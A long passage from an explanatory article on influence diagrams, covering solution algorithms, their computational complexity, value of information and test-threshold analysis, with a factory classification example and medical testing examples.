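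The usual objection to following the plan is that it was made in the past. Once the person knows the ticket is between 1 and 34, they prefer $2,400, and since nobody is forcing them to gamble, it's hard to see why they should act against that preference. A defender of resolute choice can answer that having made a plan is part of the person's situation and can affect what they have reason to do. This answer is more convincing when the person would otherwise keep paying for protection against their own later choices.

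Resolute choice resembles possibilism, but possibilists say that the professor ought to agree even if they won't write the review. A resolute professor does write it, so an actualist would also tell them to agree. In practice, whether to rely on resolute choice depends on how confident people should be in their own resolve. Someone who has broken the same resolution every year has good evidence that they will break it again, so sophisticated choice is safer for them.

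Automating the later decision is often easier than relying on willpower. The manager could program the service software to order a repair whenever the report is "easy", so that no one has to make the decision again. For the component with p_1 = 0.10, this raises the best available utility from −15 to about −11.4, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than about 3.6 per component.

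## How are large influence diagrams solved?

The factory's diagram has only 576 combinations of states, so a spreadsheet can go through them all. For a much larger diagram, a program must find the best strategy without listing every combination. Most methods do this by handling a few nodes at a time. How well that works depends on how densely the arrows connect the nodes and whether each decision maker remembers the past.

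### Reversing arrows and removing nodes

In the 1980s, Olmsted and Shachter developed a method that solves an influence diagram directly, without building a decision tree. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) presents an algorithm that does this for any well-formed influence diagram by removing one node at a time. Each removal leaves the best expected utility unchanged, so when only the value node remains, its single entry is the best expected utility of the original diagram.

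Shenoy demonstrates the method on the physician from the earlier example. As before, the disease has probability 0.10, the pathological state 0.80 with the disease and 0.15 without it, and the symptom 0.70 with the state and 0.20 without it. The utilities are:

| | State and disease | State only | Disease only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Don't treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

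The physician knows the symptom when choosing a treatment, but not the disease or the pathological state. The solver must therefore remove the disease and state nodes first, then the treatment node, then the symptom node.

Suppose disease goes first. Its arrow to the pathological state is in the way, because a chance node can be averaged out only when its one remaining arrow leads to the value node. Bayes' theorem reverses the arrow:

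P(state) = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215

P(disease | state) = 0.08 / 0.215 ≈ 0.372

P(disease | no state) = 0.02 / 0.785 ≈ 0.025

Averaging the utilities over disease with these probabilities gives a smaller table. For example, treating a patient who has the state has an expected utility of 10 × 0.372 + 6 × 0.628 ≈ 7.49.

| | State | No state |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 7.49 | 4.10 |
| Don't treat | 1.26 | 9.77 |

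The pathological state still has an arrow to the symptom. Reversing it gives a probability of 0.3075 for the symptom, and the state then has probability 0.489 in patients with the symptom and 0.093 in those without. Averaging again removes the state:

| | Symptom | No symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 5.76 | 4.42 |
| Don't treat | 5.60 | 8.98 |

Removing the treatment node means taking the larger number in each column and recording which treatment choice it came from. This gives the same policy as the decision tree, which is to treat only patients with the symptom. Averaging over the symptom then gives the policy's expected utility, 7.988.

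The factory reversed an arrow in the same way when it turned the shares of each kind of component with a certain pattern, 4% and 36%, into p_1 = 0.10. In general, reversing an arrow from X to Y gives each node the other's parents. If A, B and C are the parents of X only, of both nodes, and of Y only, the new tables are

P(y | a, b, c) = Σ_x P(y | x, b, c) P(x | a, b)

P(x | y, a, b, c) = P(y | x, b, c) P(x | a, b) / P(y | a, b, c)

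In *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation*, Hansen, Shi and Khaled list the conditions for each step. An arrow from X to Y cannot be reversed if a second path leads from X to Y, because the reversal would create a cycle. A decision node can be removed when its only outgoing arrow leads to the value node and the decision maker knows the states of all the value node's other parents. A chance or decision node with no outgoing arrows can simply be deleted.

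Shenoy counts 49 arithmetic operations for the medical example, compared with 59 for the decision tree. The tree needs more because preparing it involves multiplying out all eight combinations of disease, state and symptom, whereas solving the diagram removes disease before dealing with the symptom. The order of removal matters more here than the choice between tree and diagram. Removing the pathological state before the disease gives the same answer but takes 71 operations, counted the same way, because the first reversal then makes disease a parent of the symptom and so enlarges the tables.

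### Eliminating variables without dividing

Many of those 49 operations are unnecessary. Shenoy points out that the method divides by 0.215 and 0.3075 and later multiplies by the same numbers. The divisions keep every table a proper conditional probability table, which an influence diagram requires but which isn't needed to compute the answer.

Without them, one can multiply each utility by the probability of its combination of disease and state, and add over disease. Treating contributes 10 × 0.08 + 6 × 0.135 = 1.61 through patients with the state and 3.22 through those without. Not treating contributes 0.27 and 7.67. Bringing in the symptom gives

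treat, symptom: 0.70 × 1.61 + 0.20 × 3.22 = 1.771

don't treat, symptom: 0.70 × 0.27 + 0.20 × 7.67 = 1.723

treat, no symptom: 0.30 × 1.61 + 0.80 × 3.22 = 3.059

don't treat, no symptom: 0.30 × 0.27 + 0.80 × 7.67 = 6.217

The better options add up to 1.771 + 6.217 = 7.988, after 31 operations.

Large influence diagrams can be solved by variable elimination. To eliminate a variable, a program combines all the tables that mention it, then sums over its states if it is a chance variable or takes the maximum if it is a decision. The result is a new table over the other variables in those tables. Since a table over k two-state variables has 2^k entries, the size of the largest table mostly determines the amount of computation.

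Treewidth measures how small one can keep that table. It is the number of variables handled together in the largest step, minus one, under the best order of elimination. In the medical example the largest steps involve three variables, so the treewidth is 2. A chain of events in which each depends only on the one before has treewidth 1, however long it is. Adding arrows between distant events raises the treewidth, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially with it. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so programs use rules of thumb.

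In a Bayesian network, eliminating the variables in any order gives the right answer because all the operations are sums. An influence diagram also contains maximizations, so variables that are unobserved when a decision is made must be eliminated before that decision, and observed ones after it.

This constraint can make the tables much larger. For example, a disease might cause twenty symptoms independently, and a physician might see all twenty before choosing whether to treat. A program could calculate the probability of the disease in a Bayesian network by processing one symptom at a time, without needing a table over more than two variables. But to find the physician's whole policy, it must eliminate the disease before the symptoms, which creates a table over all twenty symptoms and the treatment, with about two million entries. Someone with a single patient can avoid this by entering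 that patient's symptoms first. The factory does the same when it classifies one component whose measurements it already has.

Jensen and colleagues organize variable elimination with a strong junction tree. Their program first drops the arrows' directions and connects all nodes that appear in the same probability or utility table. It then goes through the variables in a permitted elimination order and adds any links that eliminating each one would create. The resulting groups of fully connected nodes, called cliques, become the nodes of a tree. Any variable shared by two cliques also appears in every clique on the path between them.

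The medical problem has two cliques, one with disease, state and treatment and the other with state, symptom and treatment. The algorithm averages out disease in the first clique, passes a small table over the shared variables, state and treatment, to the second, and finishes the calculation there. In a larger tree, such messages travel from the leaves to the root. The tree is called "strong" because its structure guarantees that the sums and maximizations in each clique can be done in the permitted order. Jensen and colleagues' method still uses division, but only in the tables that two cliques share.

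The paper's example has twelve chance nodes and four decisions. If each had two states, a single table over all of them would have 65,536 entries, while the junction tree's nine cliques would have 112 in total. Building the tree also shows which earlier observations are irrelevant to a decision, because the tree has no link from the decision to them.

### Treating utilities as probabilities

Programs for Bayesian networks can solve influence diagrams too, once someone has rewritten the decisions and utilities as uncertain events. The method dates from 1988 and comes from Cooper, in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*. Each decision becomes a chance node with arbitrary probabilities, which don't matter because the program always sets the node to one particular alternative. The value node becomes an event V that either happens or doesn't, with probability

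P(V | parents) = (U − U_min) / (U_max − U_min)

For the factory, the lowest utility is −335 and the highest 165. The four entries of the matrix therefore become probabilities of 0.7 for U_00, 0 for U_01, 0.6 for U_10 and 1 for U_11. For the component with p_1 = 0.10,

P(V | class 0) = 0.90 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.63

P(V | class 1) = 0.90 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.64

The program only has to find which class makes V more probable. Converting back gives 500 × 0.63 − 335 = −20 and 500 × 0.64 − 335 = −15, the familiar expected utilities. (The 0.6 is the utility that the lottery method gave earlier for a loss of 35.)

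When a diagram has several decisions, Cooper's procedure works recursively through the possible observations, in effect building a decision tree as it goes. This saves memory but can take a long time. Shachter and Peot in 1992 and Zhang in 1998 published other methods based on inference in Bayesian networks. Zhang and colleagues had earlier shown how to cut a suitable diagram into portions, solve the last portion with any Bayesian network program, replace it with a table of utilities, and repeat the process on the portion before it.

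This approach lets us use approximate methods for Bayesian networks. Some of them calculate an upper and a lower bound on a probability and bring the two closer together as they run. Cooper notes that the program can stop as soon as one alternative's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others. A factory that only needs to know whether p_1 is above 0.091 could stop the program once the bounds on p_1 are 0.12 and 0.20. Other methods draw random samples and report an estimate with a standard error, but these can be very slow when the observed evidence was improbable.

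### Long histories

Policies become long when the decision maker remembers all earlier test results and decisions. With ten yes-or-no decisions and a two-result test before each, the policy for the last decision needs an entry for each of 2^19 = 524,288 possible histories.

Hansen and colleagues avoid listing these histories by describing the policy in terms of beliefs. Their model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state changes between periods and the decision maker sees only indirect signs of it. Two histories that lead to the same probabilities for the hidden state require the same decision. In the simple case of the factory, components with very different measurements but the same p_1 belong in the same class, so the threshold of 0.091 can replace a policy with a separate entry for every pattern.

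Their algorithm works backwards and keeps only the plans that would be best for some set of probabilities. For a hidden state with two possibilities, each plan's expected utility forms a straight line when plotted against the probability of one of them, and the algorithm discards every plan whose line is never the highest. The remaining plans can be much more compact than a list of histories when a problem has many stages, but the saving is smaller in short problems.

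### Improving one policy at a time

Limited memory shortens policies, but backward induction may no longer work. Zhang and colleagues found the weakest condition on a diagram's structure that guarantees the decisions can be solved one at a time. Roughly, what the decision maker knows must separate the events before the decision from the utilities that the decision can still affect. The factory's service desk meets this condition when the claim form names the device, but not otherwise.

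Lauritzen and Nilsson's single policy updating is a common method for solving large influence diagrams. It starts with any strategy, including a random one, and picks one decision. It treats all the other decisions as chance nodes with their current policies, then finds and adopts the best policy for the chosen decision. It repeats this for other decisions until no change to a single policy would raise expected utility. Expected utility never falls from one step to the next, and the method eventually stops because there are finitely many strategies.

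The method may stop at a strategy that isn't the best one. When the claim form leaves out the device, the method can stop at class 0 with refunds, which yields −20, although class 1 with repairs yields −15. Suppose both decisions start at random, with equal chances for each alternative. If the method updates the classification first, it compares −30 for class 0 with −22.5 for class 1, chooses class 1, and then chooses repairs for the desk. If it updates the desk first, it compares −25 for refunds with −27.5 for repairs, chooses refunds, and ends at −20. Running the method from several starting points makes a bad result less likely but doesn't rule it out.

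The method is fast because each update is an ordinary calculation in a junction tree. It doesn't have to eliminate the decisions in order of time, so the tree can have smaller cliques. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013; LIMIDs are limited memory influence diagrams) gives an example in which the largest clique has four variables, compared with six in the strong junction tree. If each variable has two states, the largest table has 16 entries instead of 64. In diagrams that meet certain structural conditions, the method also finds the best strategy if it updates the decisions in a suitable order.

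### How hard is the general problem?

Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011) proved in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* that finding the best strategy for a limited memory diagram is NP-complete, even for very simple diagrams. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method for one NP-complete problem would give one for all of them, a possibility known as P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. If they are right, any method that always finds the best strategy for a limited memory diagram must sometimes be slow.

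The theorem covers diagrams with a treewidth of 2, at most three states per node, and no loops even when the directions of the arrows are ignored. For these diagrams, it is NP-complete to decide whether any strategy has an expected utility above a given number. In a game from the paper that has this structure, players in separate rooms each choose whether to add a ball to an urn or remove one, without knowing what is in the urn or what the others have done. Their shared goal is to leave the urn empty. Calculating the expected utility of any one strategy is easy, but n players have 2^n strategies. The proof encodes the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, in a diagram of this kind.

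Accepting a slightly worse strategy doesn't help in general. Suppose utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, and let θ be the number of probabilities and utilities needed to specify the diagram. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than a share 2^(−θ) of the best expected utility, even if the treewidth is bounded and the diagram has no loops. For θ = 20, that share is about one millionth. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*, point out that this also applies to single policy updating. They also show that having several value nodes makes the problem no harder in this sense, because merging them into one node raises the treewidth by at most three.

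The second theorem allows nodes with any number of states. If both the treewidth and the number of states have fixed limits, a method can come within any chosen relative error ε of the best expected utility, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and in 1/ε. In the 2011 tests, this method was slower on average than an exact one for almost every type of diagram, because grouping similar solutions took extra work.

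These theorems describe the worst cases, and many diagrams are easier. The exact algorithm of Mauá and colleagues builds strategies in parts and discards a part when another does at least as well in every respect. In the claim form example, refunds yield −20 and −30 for the two classes, and repairs yield −40 and −15. Neither remedy is better for both classes, so the program keeps both. It would discard a third remedy that yielded −45 and −32, because refunds are better for both classes. In tests on 1,620 random diagrams, the algorithm solved about 96% within twelve hours each, including some with 150 nodes and one with about 10^64 strategies. An earlier method solved about 68%. Both failed when the table for a decision and its parents could have up to 64 entries.

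### Translation into an integer program

A more recent approach is to write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program and solve it with general optimization software. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them, and a mixed-integer one also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Commercial solvers have improved for decades, and they can find the best strategy even when the decision makers don't remember everything.

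A strategy is easy to express with variables that are 0 or 1. Let z(a | h) be 1 if the strategy chooses alternative a in state of information h. The difficulty is that an end result occurs only if every decision along the way allows it, so the expected utility contains products of these variables, and products are not linear. Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira's Decision Programming, published in 2022, replaces the products with path variables. A path s is one combination of states for all the chance and decision nodes, and x(s) is 1 if the strategy allows that path. With p(s) as the product of the path's chance probabilities, the program is

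maximize Σ_s p(s) U(s) x(s)

subject to

- Σ_a z(a | h) = 1 for each decision and each state of information h
- Σ x(s) ≤ Γ z(a | h) for each a and h, adding over the paths that contain both
- each z is 0 or 1, and each x lies between 0 and 1

The first constraint requires the strategy to include exactly one alternative for each state of information. The second sets x to 0 for every path that contains an alternative not in the strategy. Γ is large enough that the second constraint doesn't restrict x when z is 1. The analyst adds the same constant to all utilities to make them positive. This doesn't affect the choice of strategy, and it makes the solver set x to 1 wherever the constraints allow.

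The number of path variables grows exponentially with the number of nodes. In January 2026, Terho and colleagues published a reformulation that needs far fewer. Decisions can depend only on what the decision maker observes, so paths that differ only in unobserved events are either all allowed or all ruled out. One variable can therefore represent all of them.

The service desk illustrates this. Suppose that the technician is right 90% of the time, and count the utility of a claim as 1,000 minus its cost. There are eight paths, for two kinds of damage, two reports and two remedies. The desk sees only the report, so four variables are enough:

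| Report and remedy | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|
| Looks easy, repair | 0.63 × 700 + 0.03 × 200 = 447 |
| Looks easy, refund | 0.66 × 525 = 346.5 |
| Looks hard, repair | 0.07 × 700 + 0.27 × 200 = 103 |
| Looks hard, refund | 0.34 × 525 = 178.5 |

The solver picks one remedy for each report. The best total is 447 + 178.5 = 625.5, which corresponds to the average claim cost of 374.5 found earlier.

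Terho and colleagues also add a constraint that at most one of the new variables can be 1 for each combination of observed chance events. This doesn't change the best strategy, but it helps the solver. The solver starts by allowing fractional values of z to get an upper limit on the expected utility. The constraint brings that limit closer to the true maximum, so the solver can discard whole groups of strategies sooner.

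### Tail risk and limits on probabilities

Integer programs can also pursue goals other than expected utility. One is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average utility over the worst share α of outcomes. Take a component with p_1 = 0.05, using the constructed figures in which every claim costs 475. Class 0 has an expected utility of −2.5 and class 1 has −25. But over the worst 10% of outcomes, class 0 averages

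[0.035 × (−460) + 0.00875 × (−85) + 0.05625 × 15] / 0.1 = −160

while class 1 averages −35. A manager who cared only about this tail would assign class 1, though that makes little sense for a factory that handles thousands of components.

Backward induction can't generally maximize CVaR, because whether an outcome belongs to the worst 10% depends on the possible outcomes on other branches. The integer program can maximize it by adding variables for the probability of each possible utility and for how much of that probability falls in the tail. The constraint on the merged variables must then require "exactly one" instead of "at most one", because otherwise the solver could raise the average by leaving out bad outcomes.

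A chance constraint limits the probability of some event. For example, the manager could require that no more than 2% of components lead to a claim. That probability is another weighted sum of the path variables, but backward induction can't easily enforce the limit, because allowing claims on one branch leaves less of the 2% for the others. With a limit of zero, the same constraint can enforce a budget or rule out using equipment that nobody has bought. Analysts need to be careful about simplifying the diagram first, because an observation that is irrelevant to expected utility may be relevant to CVaR or to a chance constraint.

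### Computing times

Terho and colleagues compared their formulation with Decision Programming and a method based on rooted junction trees. *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) introduced the junction tree method, which groups the diagram's nodes into a tree of clusters and defines optimization variables for the states of each cluster. Each node has a cluster that includes its parents, and the clusters follow the direction of the diagram's arrows.

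There were three main test problems, each with 50 random sets of numbers per size:

- An operator decides whether to inspect a turbine or its sensor, and then how much maintenance to do. The test varied the number of states of each chance event.
- An oil prospector chooses which geological tests to order before deciding whether to drill. The test varied the number of tests available.
- A water manager chooses how closely to monitor a polluted lake and how much clean water to add. The goal here was the best CVaR for the worst 20% of outcomes.

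The table gives average times with the solver's default settings, including the time to set up the program. Each run had a limit of one hour and 16 GB of memory.

| Problem | New formulation | Rooted junction tree | Decision Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine, 3 states | 2.6 s | 42 s | out of memory |
| Turbine, 6 states | 1,111 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| Oil, 6 tests | 10 s | 804 s | 1,878 s |
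| Oil, 7 tests | 107 s | unsolved | unsolved |
| Lake, 8 states | 0.7 s | 588 s | unsolved |
| Lake, 10 states | 1.7 s | unsolved | unsolved |

In the turbine problem, the gain comes from having fewer combinations to represent. The problem has nine chance nodes and two decisions with three alternatives each, so six states per chance node give about 91 million paths. Only five of the chance nodes inform a decision, which leaves about 70,000 combinations. More states also allow a more accurate model when the underlying quantities are continuous, such as the condition of a turbine. However, the new formulation ran out of memory with eight oil tests.

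Rooted junction trees remain better for problems that repeat the same structure in every period, such as Lauritzen and Nilsson's pig breeder, who tests and treats every month. Each month connects directly only to the next, so the treewidth stays small however long the breeder continues. The new formulation needs a variable for every combination of observations and decisions. With two test results and two treatments a month, it needs 4^12, or nearly 17 million, after a year. Rooted junction trees also become the better choice for the oil problem if the prospector can see each test result before ordering the next. The number of strategy variables then grows exponentially with the number of tests, and the rooted junction tree is faster because it gives the solver a tighter upper limit.

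## When should one gather more information before classifying?

So far the factory has classified each component using measurements it already had. It could also test the component further before classifying it. This adds two nodes to the influence diagram: a decision node for whether to run the test and a chance node for the result, which can be "short", "long" or "none". Arrows go from the true class and the decision to test to the result, and an informational arc goes from the result to the assigned class. The decision to test also has an arrow to the value node, because testing costs money.

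### What a test is worth

Suppose that a bench test reports "short" for 90% of short-durability components and "long" for 80% of long-durability ones. (These figures, and the testing costs below, are invented.) For the component with p_1 = 0.10, and with U_01 at its original −335, the two results have these consequences:

| Result | Probability | p_1 after the result | Better class | Expected utility |
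|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 0.27 | 0.333 | 1 | 31.7 |
| "Long" | 0.73 | 0.014 | 0 | 10.2 |

Averaged over the two test results, the expected utility is 0.27 × 31.7 + 0.73 × 10.2, or about 16. Without the test, the factory's best expected utility is −15. The value of information is therefore 31, and the test is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

In general, the value of observing X before making decision D is the highest expected utility achievable in the diagram with an informational arc from X to D, minus the highest achievable without that arc. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) traces this definition to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. In a diagram with several decisions, adding the arc may change the best policy for all of them, not only D.

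The value of perfect information is the value of observing the uncertain event itself. If the factory knew the component's true class, it would gain 15 with probability 0.9 and 165 with probability 0.1, which averages 30. Perfect information is therefore worth 45. No durability test can be worth more than this, so the factory can reject one that costs 50 regardless of its accuracy.

By Good's theorem, the value of information is never negative before costs. But a test, like the technician's report, has value only if at least one possible result would change the choice. Allenbrand proves this in general. The bench test has no value for a component with p_1 = 0.01, because a result of "short" raises p_1 only to 0.043, still below the class threshold of 0.091. It also has no value when p_1 = 0.5, because a result of "long" lowers p_1 only to 0.11, still above the threshold.

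The same reasoning applies to improvements in accuracy. For the component with p_1 = 0.10, raising the test's detection rate for short-durability components by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.10 × 500 = 0.5, and the same increase for long-durability components is worth 0.01 × 0.90 × 50 = 0.45. For the components with p_1 of 0.01 or 0.5, a slightly better test is worth no more than the existing one.

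### Two thresholds for testing

The factory can work out the range of p_1 in which testing is worthwhile, instead of calculating the value of a test for each component. Pauker and Kassirer published the limits of such a range for medical tests in 1980. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give them in the following form.

Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, b the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and l the net loss from treating someone who doesn't. Without a test, the doctor should treat if p is above the class threshold, which in these symbols is

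ρ = l / (l + b)

For the factory, "treating" means assigning class 1, so b = 500, l = 50 and ρ ≈ 0.091.

A test's sensitivity, Se, is the share of ill patients who test positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of healthy patients who test negative. Let t be the cost of the test, including any harm to the patient. If p is below ρ, the doctor would not treat without a test. Testing then gains b for each ill patient with a positive result and loses l for each healthy patient with one:

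p Se b − (1 − p)(1 − Sp) l − t

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the test threshold:

p = [(1 − Sp) l + t] / [(1 − Sp) l + Se b]

If p is above ρ, the doctor would treat without a test. Testing now saves l for each healthy patient with a negative result, but each ill patient with a negative result misses out on b:

(1 − p) Sp l − p (1 − Se) b − t

This is zero at the test-treatment threshold:

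p = [Sp l − t] / [Sp l + (1 − Se) b]

Below the test threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two thresholds, the doctor should test and act on the result. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

If the bench test costs 5, the factory's thresholds are

test: (0.2 × 50 + 5) / (0.2 × 50 + 0.9 × 500) = 15/460 ≈ 0.033

test-treatment: (0.8 × 50 − 5) / (0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 500) = 35/90 ≈ 0.389

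A component with p_1 between these values should go to the test bench. The test is worth most when p_1 equals ρ, because the factory is then indifferent between the two classes. Its value there is about 31.8, so the factory should never use the test if it costs more than that.

The philosopher Charles Peirce had already used the formula for low probabilities in 1884, to calculate the average profit from predicting tornadoes. He did not consider the case in which a tornado is so likely that people would take precautions anyway.

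One can also use the thresholds to check the assumptions behind a guideline. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised doctors not to test for stable coronary artery disease if its probability was below 15% or above 85%. Its reason was that non-invasive heart tests have a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%. The formulas give exactly these limits if t = 0 and b = l. Böttcher and Felder therefore object that the guideline ignores the cost of testing and assumes that missing the disease is as bad as treating a healthy person.

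### Combining tests and choosing their order

Doctors often have several tests available. Under an AND rule, the doctor gives the second test only if the first is positive, and treats only if both are positive. Under an OR rule, the doctor gives the second test only if the first is negative, and treats if either is positive. With three tests, the doctor can also follow the majority of results, giving the third test only if the first two disagree.

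If two tests are independent given the disease, the rules have these sensitivities and specificities:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Se_1 Se_2 | 1 − (1 − Sp_1)(1 − Sp_2) |
| OR | 1 − (1 − Se_1)(1 − Se_2) | Sp_1 Sp_2 |

The AND rule gives fewer false alarms but misses more cases, so it suits low probabilities, while the OR rule suits high ones. Suppose the factory has a second bench test with the same accuracy and cost (5) as the first. For a component with p_1 = 0.10, the AND rule raises the value of testing from 31 to 33.7. Only 27% of such components need the second test, so the average added cost is 1.35. For a component with p_1 = 0.30, the OR rule raises the value from 13 to 20.9, at an average added cost of 2.95.

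Two tests can be valuable together even if neither has any value alone. For a component with p_1 = 0.01, one "short" result doesn't change the class, but two raise p_1 to 0.17, which is enough to change it. The pair is worth 2.07. If each test cost only 1, the AND rule would cost 1.21 on average and so be worthwhile, but an analyst who evaluated the tests one at a time would reject both.

The order of the tests affects the cost of the combination but not its sensitivity or specificity. Under the AND rule, the average cost is t_1 plus t_2 times the probability that the first test is positive, so it is best to start with a test that is cheap or seldom positive. Under the OR rule, it is best to start with one that is cheap or often positive.

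Böttcher and Felder apply these ideas to three diseases. For prostate cancer, they consider two blood tests and an ultrasound scan through the rectum. The free-to-total PSA test (FT) has a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.40. The human kallikrein 2 test (hK2) has a sensitivity of 0.51 and a specificity of 0.78. They assume that each blood test costs 1% of the benefit of treating a cancer and that the ultrasound costs 10%. If ρ is 0.26, the best procedure is as follows:

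| Probability of cancer | Best procedure |
|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Neither test nor treat |
| 0.12 to 0.27 | hK2, then FT if positive; treat if both are positive |
| 0.27 to 0.44 | FT alone |
| 0.44 to 0.63 | FT, then hK2 if negative; treat if either is positive |
| Above 0.63 | Treat without testing |

If FT were the only test, then by the threshold formulas it would be worth using between 0.20 and 0.57. With hK2 also available, testing is worthwhile over a wider range, but FT alone is best in only part of its original range.

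Most men are below the lowest limit in the table. In Germany the probability of developing prostate cancer within ten years is 0.4% for men aged 45 and 6.7% for men aged 75, so the best choice under the model is not to test at either age. Testing men over 65 makes sense only if the benefit of treating a cancer is more than ten times the harm of treating a healthy man. The comparison is rough because a ten-year risk of developing cancer is not the probability of having it now. In addition, the accuracy figures come from men who already had raised PSA levels, and the tests may be less accurate for others.

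For colorectal cancer, the options are a fecal immunochemical test (FIT) for $19, a stool DNA test for $649 and a colonoscopy for $1,400. For someone with a 2% probability of cancer, FIT alone is best if b is more than 20 times l. If b/l is between 2.33 and 20, the doctor should follow a positive FIT with the DNA test. If b/l is below 2.33, the doctor should also follow a positive DNA test with a colonoscopy. On sensitivity and specificity alone, combinations of tests do better than FIT, but FIT is so cheap that it can still be the best choice.

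Many patients with suspected coronary disease have a much higher probability of being ill, so more combinations of tests are useful. If b = l, it is best to combine CT angiography with stress echocardiography, using the AND rule up to a probability of about 50% and the OR rule at high probabilities. An exercise treadmill test is never best alone. But if treating healthy people does very little harm, the treadmill test can be a sensible first step before angiography under the OR rule, because it costs $100 instead of $394.

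All these results assume that the tests are independent given the disease. Böttcher and Felder say that this simplifies the mathematics and that manufacturers usually don't report how their tests' errors overlap, but they acknowledge that results may be correlated in practice. The assumption is doubtful for FIT and the stool DNA test, since both detect hemoglobin, and a healthy person who bleeds for some other reason might test positive on both. FIT gives a false alarm for 3.6% of healthy people and the DNA test for 10.2%. About 0.4% of healthy people test positive on both if the errors are independent, but 3.6% do if everyone with a false alarm on FIT also has one on the DNA test. In that case, the DNA test corrects none of FIT's false alarms.

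### When the graph shows that an observation is worthless

If tests are independent given the disease, an influence diagram has no arrows between their results. The arrows can sometimes show that an observation is worthless for a decision before anyone specifies probabilities or utilities.

To find out, one examines every path between the observation and the utilities, including paths that run against the direction of the arrows. A node along a path can block it in two ways:

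- If the path's two arrows at the node do not both point into it, the node blocks the path when the decision maker knows its state. For example, a classifier's score depends on the true class only through the measurements, so someone who knows the measurements learns nothing more about the true class from the score.
- If both arrows point into the node, it blocks the path unless the decision maker knows its state or the state of something downstream of it. For example, a device might break because of a weak component or a rough customer. These causes are independent, but once the factory knows that the device broke, learning that the customer was gentle makes a weak component more likely.

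Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them has a node that blocks it. An informational arc from X to D is unnecessary if D and everything else the decision maker knows at D d-separate X from all the value nodes that D can affect. Removing such an arc never lowers the best expected utility. It may make another arc unnecessary, so one continues until no unnecessary arcs are left. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that the order of removal does not affect the final graph.

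When the factory's service desk chooses a remedy after a claim, the original measurements are irrelevant, but the diagram as first drawn doesn't show this. It has an open path from the measurements through the true class and the breakage to the single value node. The measurements are irrelevant only because the probabilities make a claim impossible unless the device broke.

The analyst can show this by splitting the value node in two. One node covers the sale and any lost customers, with arrows from the assigned class, breakage and claim. The other covers the cost of the remedy, with arrows from the assigned class, repair difficulty and remedy. The desk's choice affects only the cost of the remedy, and what the desk knows blocks every path from the measurements to that cost. The analyst can therefore remove the arrow from the measurements to the remedy.

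Nilsson and Lauritzen had shown that an observation is worthless if this procedure removes its arc. van Merwijk and colleagues proved the converse for observations of chance nodes: if the arc remains, the observation has positive value for some probabilities and utilities. This makes the criterion complete. However, an observation whose arc remains can still be worthless for particular probabilities and utilities. The arc from the measurements to the remedy in the factory's original diagram is an example.

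The theorem applies to soluble diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that one can optimize each without knowing the policies for the earlier ones. All diagrams with no-forgetting are soluble, but the factory's diagram is not soluble if the claim form omits the kind of device.

With one decision, it can be easy to construct an example in which information is valuable. If someone gets a utility of 1 for correctly guessing a fair coin toss, seeing the coin first raises their expected utility from 0.5 to 1. With two decisions, a second person who sees the coin later may be able to make up for the first person's ignorance. Van Merwijk and colleagues prevent this by making the first guess determine which digit of a random string the second person sees. The second person must then report a digit and its position. They can be sure of getting the digit right only by reporting the one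 they saw, and its position reveals the first guess.

Memories of earlier decisions are an exception to the theorem. If two choices ought to match, the decision maker can fix both in advance, so it doesn't need to remember the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues also apply the criterion to an AI system that receives suggested actions from a person, and confirm that the suggestions can be valuable to the system as evidence about its goals.

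### MEDIASTINET, a diagram for lung cancer

In *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging*, Luque, Díez and Disdier (2016) built MEDIASTINET, a full-size influence diagram for non-small cell lung cancer. Patients with this cancer may benefit from surgery if it has not spread to distant organs. The best treatment then depends mainly on whether the lymph nodes in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, are malignant. Specialists disagree about which tests to use to find this out. The diagram represents the choice of tests, followed by a choice between surgery, chemoradiotherapy and no treatment.

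The state of the lymph nodes has arrows to the results of six tests. Every patient has a CT scan. Four decisions then determine which of the other five tests to use: transbronchial needle aspiration, a PET scan, two kinds of ultrasound (EBUS, through the airways, and EUS, through the esophagus) and mediastinoscopy, a surgical procedure. The CT result has arrows to the other results because it helps the doctor decide where to put the needle, which affects the accuracy of later tests. MEDIASTINET therefore doesn't assume that all the tests are independent given the disease, although it assumes that a PET result has no effect on the accuracy of the tests that follow.

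The utilities are in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of perfect health counts as 1. Luque and colleagues convert costs into QALYs at €30,000 per QALY, an estimate of what the Spanish health system is willing to pay. They took most of the model's 46 independent parameters from the medical literature.

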